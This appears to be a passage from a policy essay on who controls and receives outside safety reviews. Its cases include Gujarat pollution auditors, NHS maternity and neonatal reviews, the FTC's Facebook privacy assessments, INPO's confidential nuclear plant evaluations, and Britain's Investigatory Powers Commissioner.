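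Sending the report to two recipients helps most when they have different reasons to ignore it. If a board committee and a regulator would each ignore three findings in ten, for unrelated reasons, both will ignore about 9% of findings. But if both approved the same faulty procedure years ago, they may ignore the same three in ten, and sending the report to a second recipient would not help.

### Changing who pays the auditor

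It is hard to tell from ordinary reviews whether a reviewer's dependence on the organisation changes the findings, because nobody knows what an independent reviewer would have found. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, solved this problem with a two-year field experiment in Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution.

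For the plants in the treatment group, the researchers changed the market to reward accurate reporting. They assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant could no longer pick a lenient auditor or drop a strict one. A central fund paid the auditors, so a plant could not threaten to withhold payment. Other people repeated the measurements at some plants, and an auditor who invented a number risked being caught. The remaining plants stayed in the old system for comparison.

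Under the old system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although the true emissions were typically higher. Honest measurements of many plants would fall on both sides of the limit, some well below it. Even without the true figures, a cluster of results just under the limit suggests that people chose them to pass.

Duflo and colleagues found that auditors under the new system reported more truthfully and falsely described a much smaller share of plants as compliant. The plants they audited then reduced their pollution. In terms of the earlier formula, the change raised the share of faults that reached the overseer, and plants then repaired some of them.

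The comparison group makes it reasonable to credit the package of random assignment, central payment and repeat checks as a whole, but not any single part of it. An auditor who no longer depends on the plant and also expects a second visit has two reasons to tell the truth. To separate the effects, researchers would need to test every combination of the three changes, which requires eight groups of plants, including one with no changes. If repeat checks accounted for most of the effect, a hospital could go on choosing its own reviewers as long as somebody rechecked a sample of their findings. If central payment accounted for most of it, a shared fund might be enough.

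The experiment also doesn't show who should receive a report. It changed the auditors' incentives inside an existing system of pollution regulation, and plants may have cleaned up because they expected the regulator to act on accurate figures. The same figures might have had no effect if only the plants' managers had received them.

How far the result applies to safety reviews depends on what the reviewer has to judge. Pollution from a chimney has a true value that a second person can measure with the right equipment. Some safety questions can be checked in the same way, such as whether the laboratory's alarm sounds when an engineer sets it off. But two honest experts can disagree about whether monthly tests are frequent enough, so a stricter second opinion would not show that the first reviewer had been too lenient. An overseer could still look for bias by giving many pairs of reviewers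 the same evidence, with one reviewer in each pair chosen by the organisation and the other by lottery. If the reviewers chosen by organisations were consistently more lenient, that would be hard to explain as honest disagreement.

Random assignment also requires enough interchangeable reviewers. RCPCH had about 70 reviewers in 2021, enough to draw lots for at least the more common kinds of review. Random assignment would be much harder in a field with only three or four competent teams, such as the evaluation of AI companies.

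Changing how reviewers are paid would not fix every fault in a review either. In the three cases that follow, control over the mandate, the evidence or the list of readers mattered most.

### Morecambe Bay: the hospital decides who reads the report

University Hospitals of Morecambe Bay, an NHS trust in north-west England, commissioned Dame Pauline Fielding to lead a review of its maternity services. She submitted her report in March 2010, according to the interview summaries of the Morecambe Bay Investigation (2014). Because the trust had commissioned the report, it controlled who else read it.

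In September 2013 the health secretary set up that investigation under Bill Kirkup, a doctor, after concerns about serious incidents at Furness General, one of the trust's hospitals. *Morecambe Bay Investigation report published*, the official announcement of the findings in 2015, describes the hospital's maternity unit as dysfunctional. Serious failures of care had led to unnecessary deaths of mothers and babies.

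One of the 44 recommendations from Kirkup's panel was that hospitals should pass relevant external reviews to the Care Quality Commission (CQC), which regulates English hospitals. Patient Safety Learning's *Morecambe Bay inquiry chief voices criticisms over East Kent hospital scandal* quotes Kirkup's later explanation that when concern about a service is great enough to prompt an outside review, the people who check its quality must have the report immediately. At Morecambe Bay, the Fielding report had not reached the regulators promptly.

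Monitor, the regulator that then oversaw the more independent NHS trusts, hired the accounting firm KPMG to identify lessons from Monitor's own dealings with Morecambe Bay between March 2009 and the end of 2011. KPMG's *Morecambe Bay Report* (2012) reprints Fielding's terms of reference and has its own confidentiality notice.

Despite Kirkup's recommendation, the same thing happened at East Kent, a trust in the south-east. The royal college for obstetricians warned in a report that senior doctors there were not turning up for shifts. A year later a baby named Harry died, and problems the college had described contributed to his death. The CQC had never received the report.

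An earlier RCPCH review of children's services had also remained private. A critic quoted in The Independent's *Previously secret report into scandal hospital reveals safety concerns dating back years* pointed out that CQC inspectors reported the same failings in 2018. The regulator had spent time finding problems that other doctors had already documented. If sharing reports is only recommended, people who may prefer to keep them private still decide whether to share them, so the mandate should require the reviewer to send the regulator a copy directly.

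### Countess of Chester: two versions of one report

In June 2016 consultants at the Countess of Chester Hospital told managers they suspected that a nurse, Lucy Letby, was deliberately harming babies in the neonatal unit. Much of what is known about the review that followed comes from the *Written Closing Submission of The Royal College of Paediatrics and Child Health* (2025), which the college prepared for the Thirlwall Inquiry. In it the college admits many mistakes, but it also had an interest in showing that the hospital had misled it.

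According to the Royal College of Paediatrics and Child Health, the medical director of the Countess of Chester Hospital, Ian Harvey, met the hospital's head of legal services, and a record of the meeting included a recommendation to involve the police. The hospital instead asked the college for a review. Harvey told Sue Eardley, who ran the college's reviews, that deaths had risen and that doctors were worried about a nurse, but the college says he was less specific than hospital staff had been in their internal discussions. At the time, the college seldom refused requests and had no way to identify risky ones.

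The reviewers' mandate was to identify any common factors or failings that might explain the rise in deaths. But the college offered a service review, in which a small team interviews staff for a day or two and considers matters such as staffing and management. Harvey expected the team to study the babies' medical notes. The mandate did not provide for that, and the reviewers were not equipped to do it. Eardley later accepted that this kind of review could not have answered the question.

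Three of the reviewers learned of the suspicions about Letby only on the first morning, 1 September. The team discussed stopping but decided to continue. Some members felt they had a duty to finish, and some still think it was useful to rule out explanations such as understaffing. Two reviewers interviewed Letby, whom the hospital had left off the interview list. The college now believes the risks of this interview outweighed its benefits, but both interviewers disagree.

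The Royal College of Paediatrics and Child Health's *Invited Review of the Neonatal service and COCH* (2016), a confidential letter sent three days after the review team's visit, set out short-term advice that included an independent disciplinary investigation. The team also recommended a separate study of the medical notes, but nobody on it told the hospital to call the police. The college now says it should have advised the hospital to contact the police or the local official who handles allegations against people who work with children.

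The college's rules allowed the board in charge of its reviews to report findings directly to a regulator if a hospital's response was inadequate. But the college had no policy on when reviewers should raise the alarm, and the reviewers thought that any referral was up to the hospital. In November a senior doctor checking the draft asked why the hospital had not involved the police if it had such suspicions. The college did not act on his question or pass it on.

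On 28 November the college sent Harvey two final reports. Eardley (2016) explained in the covering email that the confidential one was the formal version and included the personnel issues, and that the other left them out and might suit wider circulation. The confidential version, RCPCH's *Service review Countess of Chester Hospital NHS Foundation Trust*, recorded that the hospital had moved the nurse to other work ten weeks before the visit without any formal process. It advised opening an investigation into the allegations.

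Splitting the report also defeated the check for errors. Stephen Brearey, one of the consultants who had raised the alarm, had read only a redacted draft when he sent in his corrections, as his emails with Eardley show. The full version wrongly stated that the consultants' suspicions rested solely on "gut feeling", although the reviewers had a staffing analysis that linked Letby's shifts to the deaths and sudden collapses. Brearey and his colleague Ravi Jayaram could have corrected the statement if they had seen it. RCPCH says that Harvey told Eardley they had seen the full report, then told managers and board members that instinct was the consultants' only evidence.

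The college has concluded that there should never have been two versions. A more limited rule would deal with the worst of the problem. Anyone whose evidence a report describes should be able to check that description, even if other passages have to remain hidden. The public also saw only the shorter version, which the hospital put on its website, and the mother of two of the babies read the full one eight years later, according to the BBC's *Families' eight-year wait to see full Letby report*.

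The hospital did not contact the police until May 2017. Letby was later found guilty of murdering seven babies and attempting to murder seven others. The Thirlwall Inquiry's *The Report*, presented to Parliament on 15 September 2026, devotes a chapter to the college's review. Thirlwall concluded that concern for the hospital's reputation contributed to the delay in contacting the police. Channel 4 News' *How Lucy Letby’s hospital could have prevented some baby deaths* reports that none of the reviews commissioned by the hospital's leaders, internal or external, addressed whether someone was deliberately harming babies.

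The Thirlwall Inquiry's *Chapter 45* recommends that NHS England issue a one-page protocol by 31 March 2027. It would require managers to act immediately on any suspicion of deliberate harm raised in good faith, even if they do not believe it. Under such a rule in 2016, the hospital could not have used a review of staffing and management as a reason to wait.

The inquiry took Letby's guilt as its starting point. Courts have refused her attempts to appeal, but the Criminal Cases Review Commission, which investigates possible miscarriages of justice, is examining the convictions (The Irish Times, *Lucy Letby report*, 2026). Her barrister says this premise was false and that the inquiry did not properly consider the work of nearly 30 experts who dispute the prosecution's account.

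The mandate was faulty whether or not Letby was guilty. If she was, the review delayed the investigation that could have established it. She also needed a competent investigation if she was innocent, and two of the reviewers thought the hospital had failed her by leaving her without one.

### Facebook: a regulator reads the report

Sending reports to a regulator does little good if the reviewer relies on what managers say. In 2012 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, accused Facebook of misleading users about their privacy settings and how much of their data it shared with outside developers. The settlement required a privacy programme, and outside assessors sent the FTC regular reports on it.

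In July 2019 the United States government alleged that Facebook had broken the 2012 order. One of the charges, as the FTC sets out, was that the company had failed to maintain a programme reasonably designed to deal with privacy risks, which was the very thing the assessors were there to examine. The new order kept outside assessments but changed the terms:

- Facebook still selects the assessor, but the FTC has to approve the choice, according to JD Supra's *FTC unfriends Facebook but wants to*.
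- The assessor must gather facts, take samples and run tests independently. It cannot rely primarily on what Facebook's managers assert, as Hunton's *FTC announces record breaking Facebook settlement order* notes.
- Facebook must give the assessor its written privacy reviews of new products. It must also report any security incident that exposes the data of 500 or more users to both the assessor and the FTC within 30 days.
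- The assessor reports every quarter to a privacy committee of independent directors. FTC's *Facebook majority statement* (2019) explains that the committee must discuss risks with the assessor both with managers present and without them.
- Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, must certify that the company is complying. If he does so falsely, he faces civil and criminal penalties.

The rule on evidence probably matters most. Suppose Facebook has a policy of checking what outside developers do with users' data. An assessor who relies on managers can read the policy, get a signed statement that staff follow it and report that the control exists. An assessor who has to test the policy can pick 200 developers at random and look for proof that staff checked them. Both assessors are outsiders who report to the FTC, but if staff had skipped half the checks, only the second would find out.

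The order also sends the report to recipients with different powers. The committee can question managers every few months, and the FTC can go to court. Protti (2021), in *Completing a Six-Month Independent Privacy Assessment*, reported that the first assessment had gone to the committee, the FTC and the Justice Department. Protti, a chief privacy officer at Facebook, said the agreement had already improved almost every aspect of the company's approach to privacy. That is a manager's opinion of his own programme, and the assessor may no longer rely primarily on such evidence. Better evidence would be the number of gaps the assessors found before and after 2019, and how long each took to close.

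### Would organisations stop asking?

There is a reasonable case for leaving control with the organisation. A hospital that knows a report will go to its regulator may not ask for one, or may wait until it has to. If keeping control leads managers to commission more reviews, and sooner, reviewers may catch faults that they would never get to see under a stricter system.

In the invented example from earlier, a confidential review that nobody outside the organisation followed up led to 24 repairs, and one that went to a regulator with a credible threat led to 54. Organisations that control the results would therefore have to commission two and a quarter times as many reviews to achieve the same number of repairs.

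There is little evidence that managers commission more reviews when they control the report. The Royal College of Paediatrics and Child Health carried out around 100 reviews in just over nine years at the request of health organisations, so some managers will pay for scrutiny on those terms. But we don't know how many would have asked if the regulator had received every report. The aviation reporting system doesn't provide that evidence either, because it protects the pilots who report hazards and not the organisations responsible for them.

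Crisp and colleagues found that many services considered a review only once their problems were entrenched and their own efforts had failed, even though they already had the control that should have encouraged them to ask early. They might have waited even longer without that control, but it was clearly not enough to make them bring reviewers in promptly.

Some managers may want outside pressure. Hospitals that received no follow-up were disappointed, and one person who had commissioned a review would have welcomed help pushing for change. A medical director who cannot persuade the board to pay for more nurses might be glad to have a regulator read the report. But Crisp and colleagues interviewed only two people who had commissioned reviews. They could not interview managers who had been deterred from doing so, and those managers' views matter most here.

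The Countess of Chester case shows why an early review isn't always a benefit. The reviewers arrived about two months after the consultants made their allegations, but the police heard nothing for another eight months. Two members of the review team remembered Harvey saying that nobody should contact the police until the review had finished. A review that managers control can replace a stronger investigation, and it would still count as a success if success were measured by the number of reviews.

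Crisp and colleagues recommended that the Royal College of Paediatrics and Child Health (RCPCH) send every report to the relevant regulator and tell hospitals so in advance. If it does, researchers could test whether this deters or delays requests for help. They could compare, before and after the change, the number of requests and how long each problem had existed when the hospital asked. Royal colleges that kept their old rules would serve as a comparison, since requests also rise and fall with NHS budgets.

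The interviewees in that study strongly supported sharing reports with regulators but disagreed about publishing them. A hospital could therefore choose when to request a review and correct errors in the draft, but not decide whether the regulator sees the report. Where the law requires a review, there is no risk of discouraging organisations from requesting one. Facebook, for example, must accept assessments for 20 years, whatever they find.

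## What have confidential inspections achieved in nuclear power?

American nuclear companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after an accident frightened them. They were not under an order like Facebook's, and they gave INPO's inspectors no legal power. INPO has sent teams into the country's commercial nuclear plants since the early 1980s and does not publish what they find. Conditions for confidential review are unusually good at these plants because the teams know the work and return regularly.

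### Why the utilities agreed to inspect one another

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost cooling water and part of its core melted. A presidential commission under John Kemeny concluded that plants needed to do more than meet government requirements. According to GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), the commission wanted the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence", and the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in response.

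Nuclear companies also had selfish reasons to support INPO. Ideastream Public Media (2002) describes it as a way for the industry to head off tighter federal regulation. Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about INPO *Hostages of Each Other* because a serious accident at one company's plant could turn the public against the whole industry. Hospitals rarely feel this pressure. The deaths at Morecambe Bay, for example, did not put maternity units elsewhere at risk of closure.

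The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, licenses and inspects plants and can fine or close them. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) cannot license, fine or close a plant. It sets objectives above the legal minimum, leaves each company to decide how to meet them, and relies on pressure from other members. A plant can therefore fall short of INPO's objectives without breaking any NRC rule.

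INPO also collects accounts of breakdowns and mistakes, picks out those that could happen elsewhere and warns the other owners. A confidential system can spread lessons this way if the other plants are among the named recipients.

### Two weeks at a plant in Georgia

The NRC has released more than a dozen INPO evaluations from the early 1980s in response to a freedom of information request. INPO's *Evaluation of Edwin I. Hatch Nuclear Plant* (1982) covers its first visit to Georgia Power's two-reactor plant, which ran from the last week of October 1981 into the first week of November. The team examined training, operations, maintenance, radiation protection and chemistry, technical support, and administration. They interviewed staff, read records and watched people work, then compared what they saw with the best practice in the industry.

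On 5 November the team presented its findings to the plant's managers at an exit meeting. Georgia Power wrote an answer to each finding, usually with a date for the repair, and INPO went through the answers with managers on 17 December. The final report lists each finding with the recommendation and the company's answer. INPO concluded that qualified staff were operating the plant safely, but most of the report covers what needed to improve.

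The evaluators found that supervisors were "not always enforcing compliance with radiological protection procedures and requirements." In one example, a monitor sounded an alarm when a worker checked his hands and feet, but the foreman did not make him check the rest of his body. The evaluators also cited the plant's own reports for the previous 18 months, which showed operators frequently breaking radiation rules. Supervisors had received copies of these reports. The table gives Georgia Power's response to this finding and three others.

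| What the evaluators found | What Georgia Power answered |
|---|---|
| Supervisors let staff break radiation rules | A memo of 4 November had restated the rules, so the item "may be considered complete" |
| Staff had stuck notes and drawings on control panels, with no system for keeping them correct | Staff had removed them by 4 November, and a new log would control information tags |
| Machines for detecting radioactivity in workers' bodies stood where background radiation could confuse the results | The company expected to finish changes to the building by September 1982 |
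| Faults that the team saw in the plant were missing from the list of repair requests | Staff would inspect the plant routinely and request repairs for minor faults as well |

INPO considered all the answers satisfactory, but it had little basis for judging the memo that way. Eighteen months of reports had not made supervisors enforce the rules, and there was little reason to expect a memo to do more. A count of monitor alarms, and of the full-body checks that followed them, would have been better evidence.

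INPO asked the company for a written account of its progress after six months. At that stage INPO relied on the company's word, as the Royal College of Paediatrics and Child Health did in its follow-up meetings. Unlike the College, INPO returns to each plant. By 1991 it was evaluating each one about every 17 months, so the next team could watch the foremen itself.

INPO also began grading plants from 1 (the best) to 5. The company's chief executive receives the grade, and the heads of the companies learn how their plants compare at a private annual meeting. INPO tries to make them feel the kind of embarrassment that Wisconsin's hospital managers felt, but in front of a few dozen people who understand the grades.

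INPO's grades also put financial pressure on utilities. In 1991 GAO reported that INPO gave its evaluations to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), an insurer sponsored by the utilities, which can take the grades into account when it sets premiums. NEIL covers damage to the plant and part of the cost of replacement electricity while a reactor is out of action. Insurers that covered the companies' liability to other people, such as a plant's neighbours, did not get copies.

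### INPO's argument for secrecy

When GAO asked what would happen if the public could read INPO's evaluations, INPO officials predicted that staff would be less open and companies would cooperate less. They also predicted that managers defending their reputation and finances would try to meet the law's requirements rather than exceed them. The officials objected that publication would turn INPO into something like a regulator, when its job was to help.

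They also argued that outsiders could misread the reports. Because INPO lists shortfalls against a standard of excellence, a layperson could read the Hatch evaluation and think that a plant the team considered safe was close to disaster. This is a real problem, but a plain summary of how serious each finding is would solve much of it.

The prediction about defensiveness is also plausible, given how American bank regulators' orders changed once they were public. But GAO reported INPO's views without testing them, and the NRC's staff only referred GAO back to INPO's position and to a court ruling in its favour. Some findings also don't depend on candour, such as the notes on the control panels at Hatch, which inspectors could see without being told.

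### Peach Bottom: a warning to the chairman

When a company does not respond, INPO can take its complaint to more senior people. Rees illustrates this with Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania. TMIA's *Peach Bottom Chronology*, compiled by a local group that campaigns on nuclear safety, reports that an INPO study in December 1985 found performance was still declining. INPO listed 431 shortfalls, 141 of them concerning what staff did. Some of the plant's operators were reading unauthorised material at work.

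In January INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote to John Everett, chairman of Philadelphia Electric, which ran the plant. He called its standards "unacceptably low" and feared that poor control of radioactivity could spread contamination outside the site. He predicted that staff would not perform better without a personal acknowledgement from Everett.

The regulator, the NRC, was also pressing the company. In June 1986 it fined the company $200,000 for violations caused by licensed operators' errors, and described the operations staff as generally complacent. The NRC's most senior official below the commissioners wrote to the company's chairman too.

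Neither letter was enough. In March 1987 the NRC received information that operators had been sleeping in the control room and had sometimes left it unattended. According to Stello's *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company* (1988), the NRC confirmed this in the first stages of an investigation and ordered both reactors shut on 31 March. That September the NRC's chairman, Lando Zech, blamed sloppy management and told the company's executives that they could not restart the plant soon, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987).

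INPO's criticism then became harsher. Pate called the plant "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation" and saw a major breakdown in its management. By late January 1988 Philadelphia Electric was assuring the NRC that it was acting on INPO's findings and Pate's recommendations. The company's president, John Austin, resigned on 3 February, after INPO's criticism had become public (TMIA, 2019).

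INPO saw the trouble at Peach Bottom early. Pate wrote to Everett more than a year before the shutdown, and INPO's study had identified the lax discipline, although it mentioned operators reading but not sleeping. But the confidential warning did not get the problem fixed. The company changed its leadership only after the NRC had closed the plant, which cost money every day, and the public had heard what INPO thought. Peach Bottom is therefore better evidence for peer pressure backed by a regulator than for peer pressure alone.

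### A regulator that reads the reports but does not keep them

The NRC's resident inspectors, who are stationed at the plants, could read INPO's evaluations there. Under the NRC's manual, they could not take the documents away, copy them or use them as a basis for regulatory action. They had to compare INPO's conclusions with the NRC's own and make sure that the company had reported any significant safety problem. If an INPO finding raised an urgent safety question, the NRC could ask the company what it had done about it, but NRC staff could not give GAO an example of this.

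Until August 1990, the NRC largely let inspectors decide which INPO reports to read. It tightened the rules after a congressional subcommittee complained that the agency had licensed the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire to run at full power without reviewing certain INPO reports.

In 1991 GAO found no evidence that the NRC was using INPO's evaluations as a substitute for its own inspections. In 1982, however, the NRC had cut back its studies of how companies managed their plants because it thought that INPO was doing similar work more thoroughly. Teams of experienced NRC inspectors had studied three plants in the 1979 financial year, five in 1980 and ten in 1981, and the NRC reduced this to between three and six a year. The teams had also judged how effective INPO was, so the cut reduced the checking on INPO as well.

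The NRC's team inspections also had limits. In the summer of 1984 one team inspected Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio. The next year a series of equipment failures and operator errors disabled the system that supplies water to the plant's steam generators. The NRC had identified a weakness in that system in 1979 and recommended an extra pump, but had given the owner time to study alternatives. After the 1985 failure, the NRC decided that reviewing management was not enough and began to examine individual safety systems, from their design to their installation and testing.

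GAO's main criticism was that the NRC dropped some public warnings because INPO had already alerted the industry. The NRC publishes information notices, which tell every plant about a problem found at one or more of them. It was issuing about 90 a year, but over two years it dropped about 12 others for this reason. One would have described relief valves set wrongly at three plants, a fault that could disable a safety system. Plant owners still got the warning from INPO. The public could read the companies' reports of individual events but did not learn that the NRC thought the same thing might happen elsewhere.

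GAO recommended that the NRC issue its notices whether or not INPO had covered the subject, and GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1991) lists the recommendation as implemented. Issuing these notices does little to reduce candour, because the NRC writes them itself and can leave out INPO's analysis.

### What the public assessments left out

In December 1993 Public Citizen, a consumer group founded by Ralph Nader, released a comparison of 56 INPO documents with the NRC's published assessments of the same plants. According to Energy Daily's *Public citizen slams NRC on nuclear inspections*, the group concluded that the NRC had failed to address issues that INPO had raised in all eight areas it evaluated. Public Citizen accused the NRC of abandoning tough regulation and of shielding the industry's evaluations from scrutiny.

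Public Citizen said that the NRC's assessment of the Davis-Besse plant ignored three of the five findings in INPO's January 1993 evaluation and contradicted the other two. Responding to an Ohio senator's question about the plant, the NRC (1994) agreed that the three were missing but considered them minor or outside its requirements. It denied contradicting the other two, which concerned training.

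The most interesting of the three was about communication. INPO had watched operators handle simulated emergencies and found that they communicated poorly and that supervisors bypassed one another. In April, poor communication contributed to a real mistake that sent about 13,570 gallons of water from the reactor's cooling system to a storage tank. NRC inspectors recorded this in an inspection report. The NRC's periodic assessment mentioned the lost water but not the weak teamwork, because teamwork had caused only a few of the events in that period.

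In another finding, trivial by comparison, INPO doubted the accuracy of the badges that measure workers' exposure to radiation. The NRC had missed the problem, but only two of almost 200 test measurements exceeded the recommended margin of error, and workers' recorded doses were far below the limits.

The NRC argued that differences between its reports and INPO's were to be expected, because INPO's team describes in detail what it saw in about two weeks, while the NRC summarises inspections over one or two years. This is a fair objection to counting missing items, since many omissions may be unimportant. But the NRC was judging its own conduct, and only at one plant. It also found that the supervisor responsible for Davis-Besse had not read INPO's evaluation, although the rules required it, and that supervisors at other sites had failed to do so too.

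INPO's own reporting line also had a weakness. The executive summary of the 1993 evaluation listed only the plant's strengths, so a chief executive who read only the summary would have seen none of the five findings.

### Davis-Besse: a hole in the reactor

On 5 March 2002, workers repairing a cracked nozzle at Davis-Besse saw it tip sideways. Beside it they found a hole in the lid of the reactor vessel, the steel container that holds the nuclear fuel. The hole went through more than six inches of steel, leaving only a thin stainless-steel lining. The lining had held back the reactor's pressure, although it was not designed to. If it had burst, the reactor would have begun to lose its cooling water.

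Water leaking through cracks in the nozzle had left boric acid behind, which had eaten away the steel. NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* describes years of missed signs:

- Staff found boric acid on the lid in 1996, 1998 and 2000, and each time restarted the reactor without removing all of it. On a video from 2000, people doing the inspection are astonished by how much there is.
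- The acid also fouled the coolers inside the reactor building. Between November 1998 and May 1999 staff cleaned them 17 times while the reactor was running.
- In 1999 filters in the same building began to collect rust, and laboratory analysis pointed to a very small steam leak.
- The company could have cut openings that would have let people see and clean the whole lid. It first considered this in 1990, and from 1994 it postponed the work at least 11 times.

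The plant's own quality auditors praised the cleaning in 2000. They had relied on paperwork and had not looked at the lid or the video.

None of INPO's five findings in January 1993 concerned leaks or corrosion, but the NRC's task force estimated that the damage began around 1996, so the evaluators could not have seen it. At one visit every 17 months, INPO would have evaluated Davis-Besse about six more times before the damage was discovered. INPO's evaluations are confidential, so outsiders cannot normally learn what those teams reported. The task force found that some "third-party reviews" had noted the long history of leaks and some badly corroded fasteners on a valve, but had not connected these signs. It did not name the reviewers in that passage.

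INPO's teams may have missed the danger, which would call for better inspection methods, or they may have described it to managers who did nothing, which would call for a stronger reporting line. INPO withholds its evaluations, so outsiders lack the evidence to judge its work.

After the discovery, INPO wrote another confidential report, which someone leaked to *The New York Times* in November 2002. Ideastream Public Media reported that INPO blamed the company for putting production ahead of safety and warned other owners that the problem might be wider. INPO could evidently be blunt with its members, who got the warning as intended.

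Public oversight had done no better. The NRC's senior resident inspector knew in 2000 that there was boric acid on the lid but did not investigate or tell his supervisor. At a later U.S. House hearing, a member recalled that NRC inspectors had given the plant "green" findings, the best possible, on every aspect of its performance until the hole appeared. GAO (2004) concluded that the NRC should have identified or prevented the corrosion.

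Secrecy therefore cannot be the main explanation for the failure. People at the plant and at the NRC believed that boric acid on a hot lid would dry into harmless crystals. Tests for the NRC had shown that acid from a leaking nozzle could remove about four inches of steel in a year, but few NRC staff knew the results. Evaluators could have found the hole by insisting on seeing bare metal, even if nobody had been candid with them.

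### Who can demand the reports?

Public Citizen's nuclear campaign, the Critical Mass Energy Project, had earlier sued to obtain INPO's reports on events at plants. INPO gave these reports to the NRC on condition that the NRC did not release them without permission. American freedom of information law lets an agency withhold confidential commercial information, and in March 1990 a district court ruled against Critical Mass. According to GAO, the court found that the NRC would work less effectively if it could not keep its promise to INPO.

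The federal appeals court in Washington reached the same result in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992). It held that commercial information given voluntarily is confidential if its owner would not customarily release it to the public. The judges reasoned that companies would stop volunteering information if agencies had to publish it. Critical Mass argued that the NRC had the power to demand the reports, and that an agency and an industry could keep information secret by agreeing to call it voluntary. The court answered that the law did not require an agency to use its powers to make as much information public as possible.

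This is a serious drawback of the decision. The companies do have an incentive to share, but a regulator that dislikes controversy can also choose to handle matters privately. The 12 missing notices show that the NRC sometimes let INPO's confidential warnings replace public ones, though GAO attributed this to a wish to avoid duplication.

Information that an agency had compelled a company to provide was easier to obtain, because courts usually let the agency withhold it only if its release would cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court dropped that requirement in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). Commercial information is now confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. The court left open whether the promise is always necessary. The NRC made such a promise in its agreement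 with INPO, so INPO's reports would be hard to obtain under either decision.

Freedom of information law also covers only documents that an agency holds. If an inspector reads an evaluation at the plant and leaves it there, the agency has no copy for anyone to request. The rule against taking copies therefore protects the evaluations without a court having to consider them.

### The same idea in other countries

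Operators elsewhere learned from the 1986 explosion at Chernobyl what American operators had learned from Three Mile Island. In 1989 they founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which sends teams of experienced staff from other companies, often from other countries, to review a plant. WANO has no legal power, and its members receive the findings in confidence.

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. WANO's members agreed afterwards to more frequent reviews. They also widened the reviews to cover companies' head offices and preparation for emergencies and severe accidents. Reviewing head offices matters because plant staff depend on them to fund safety improvements such as a higher sea wall.

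INPO and WANO still operate, and neither publishes its evaluations of individual plants. A government that wants to know whether faults at a neighbouring country's reactor have been repaired normally has to ask the reactor's operator or that country's regulator.

### How much credit does INPO deserve?

American nuclear plants ran more reliably in the decades after Three Mile Island, and INPO's supporters often give it much of the credit, but its contribution is hard to separate from other changes. The NRC imposed new requirements after the accident and changed its inspections, and operators gained experience with their reactors. From the 1990s many states opened their electricity markets to competition, which gave owners a stronger incentive to keep their plants running and to close poor ones. Closing poor plants raises the industry's average even if the remaining plants don't improve.

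All the American operators belonged to INPO, so there is no comparison group of American plants that ran without it over the same decades. Improvement among plants with bad grades is also weak evidence that INPO helped. If 50 plants were equally well run but luck affected their grades, the ten with the worst grades would on average do better next time, even if their managers ignored INPO's reports.

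Reliability is also an imperfect measure of safety. Davis-Besse kept producing electricity, and would have looked good in a table of plants by output, while acid ate through the reactor's lid. It kept running partly because managers were anxious to restart it on schedule.

Insurance claims could provide a better test of whether INPO finds real dangers. If it does, plants with low grades should later have more breakdowns and damage than plants of similar age and design with high grades. This test would need no new inspections, because NEIL holds the claims and INPO holds the grades. A second test could help show whether plants repair what INPO's teams find. INPO could set the order of its visits by lottery, then compare the faults that NRC inspectors find independently at recently evaluated plants with those they find at plants still waiting.

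## How is secret security and intelligence work inspected?

INPO keeps its evaluations private mainly so that people at the plants will speak openly. In security and intelligence work, publishing the findings can be dangerous. A report on how MI5 runs an informant could get the informant killed, and a list of weak points at a missile base would help anyone planning to break in. Governments therefore usually give a few reviewers security clearance and a legal right to see secret material. The reviewers send a full report to ministers, a court or a committee of legislators, and the public gets a version with passages removed.

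These reviewers have far better access than a royal college or an accounting firm, but although they have a right to see every file, they still have to work out which ones to open.

### The Investigatory Powers Commissioner

Britain's main reviewer of this work is the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge who oversees phone tapping, computer hacking, the use of informants and other intrusive methods. His office, IPCO, took over from three older bodies in September 2017 and now covers more than 600 public authorities, including MI5, police forces and prisons.

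The prime minister appoints the commissioner for a renewable three-year term, on the recommendation of the Lord Chancellor and the country's most senior judges. Removing a commissioner early normally takes a vote of both houses of Parliament, which is strong protection. The commissioner's funding is less secure because it comes from the home secretary, who is also responsible for MI5.

Unlike INPO, the commissioner and his fellow judges can stop an operation before it starts, because one of them must normally approve a minister's warrant for the most intrusive methods. IPCO's inspectors later check what the agencies did. Officials must give them any document or information they ask for and help them use the agency's computer systems. To inspect MI5's handling of informants, known as agents, the inspectors get a complete list of those authorised during the period being inspected and choose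 which cases to examine, as IPCO (2025) explains.

Agencies must also report certain errors themselves, such as keeping data for too long. They have ten working days to do so, but this period begins only when their own procedures have established that an error occurred, so delays in establishing the error can delay the report.

Every year the commissioner writes a report in two parts, one of which is a confidential annex for techniques and operational details. The cover letter to the first report describes this as a tradition (IPCO, 2018). Under *Reports and investigation and information powers*, the relevant part of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the prime minister must publish the report and tell Parliament whether anything has been left out. The prime minister can leave out any part whose publication would, for example, harm national security, but must first consult the commissioner,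 whose agreement is not required.

The person who decides what the public reads therefore leads the government whose agencies the report may criticise. In practice the commissioner has already separated the annex from the rest, which limits the opportunity for abuse. But Parliament learns only that something is missing. The commissioner could tell it more with a redaction statement saying whether the annex would change a reader's view of an agency. The Intelligence and Security Committee, a group of members of Parliament and peers who also oversee the agencies, marks each removal from its published reports with asterisks, so readers can at least see where the gaps are.

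### The data MI5 should have deleted

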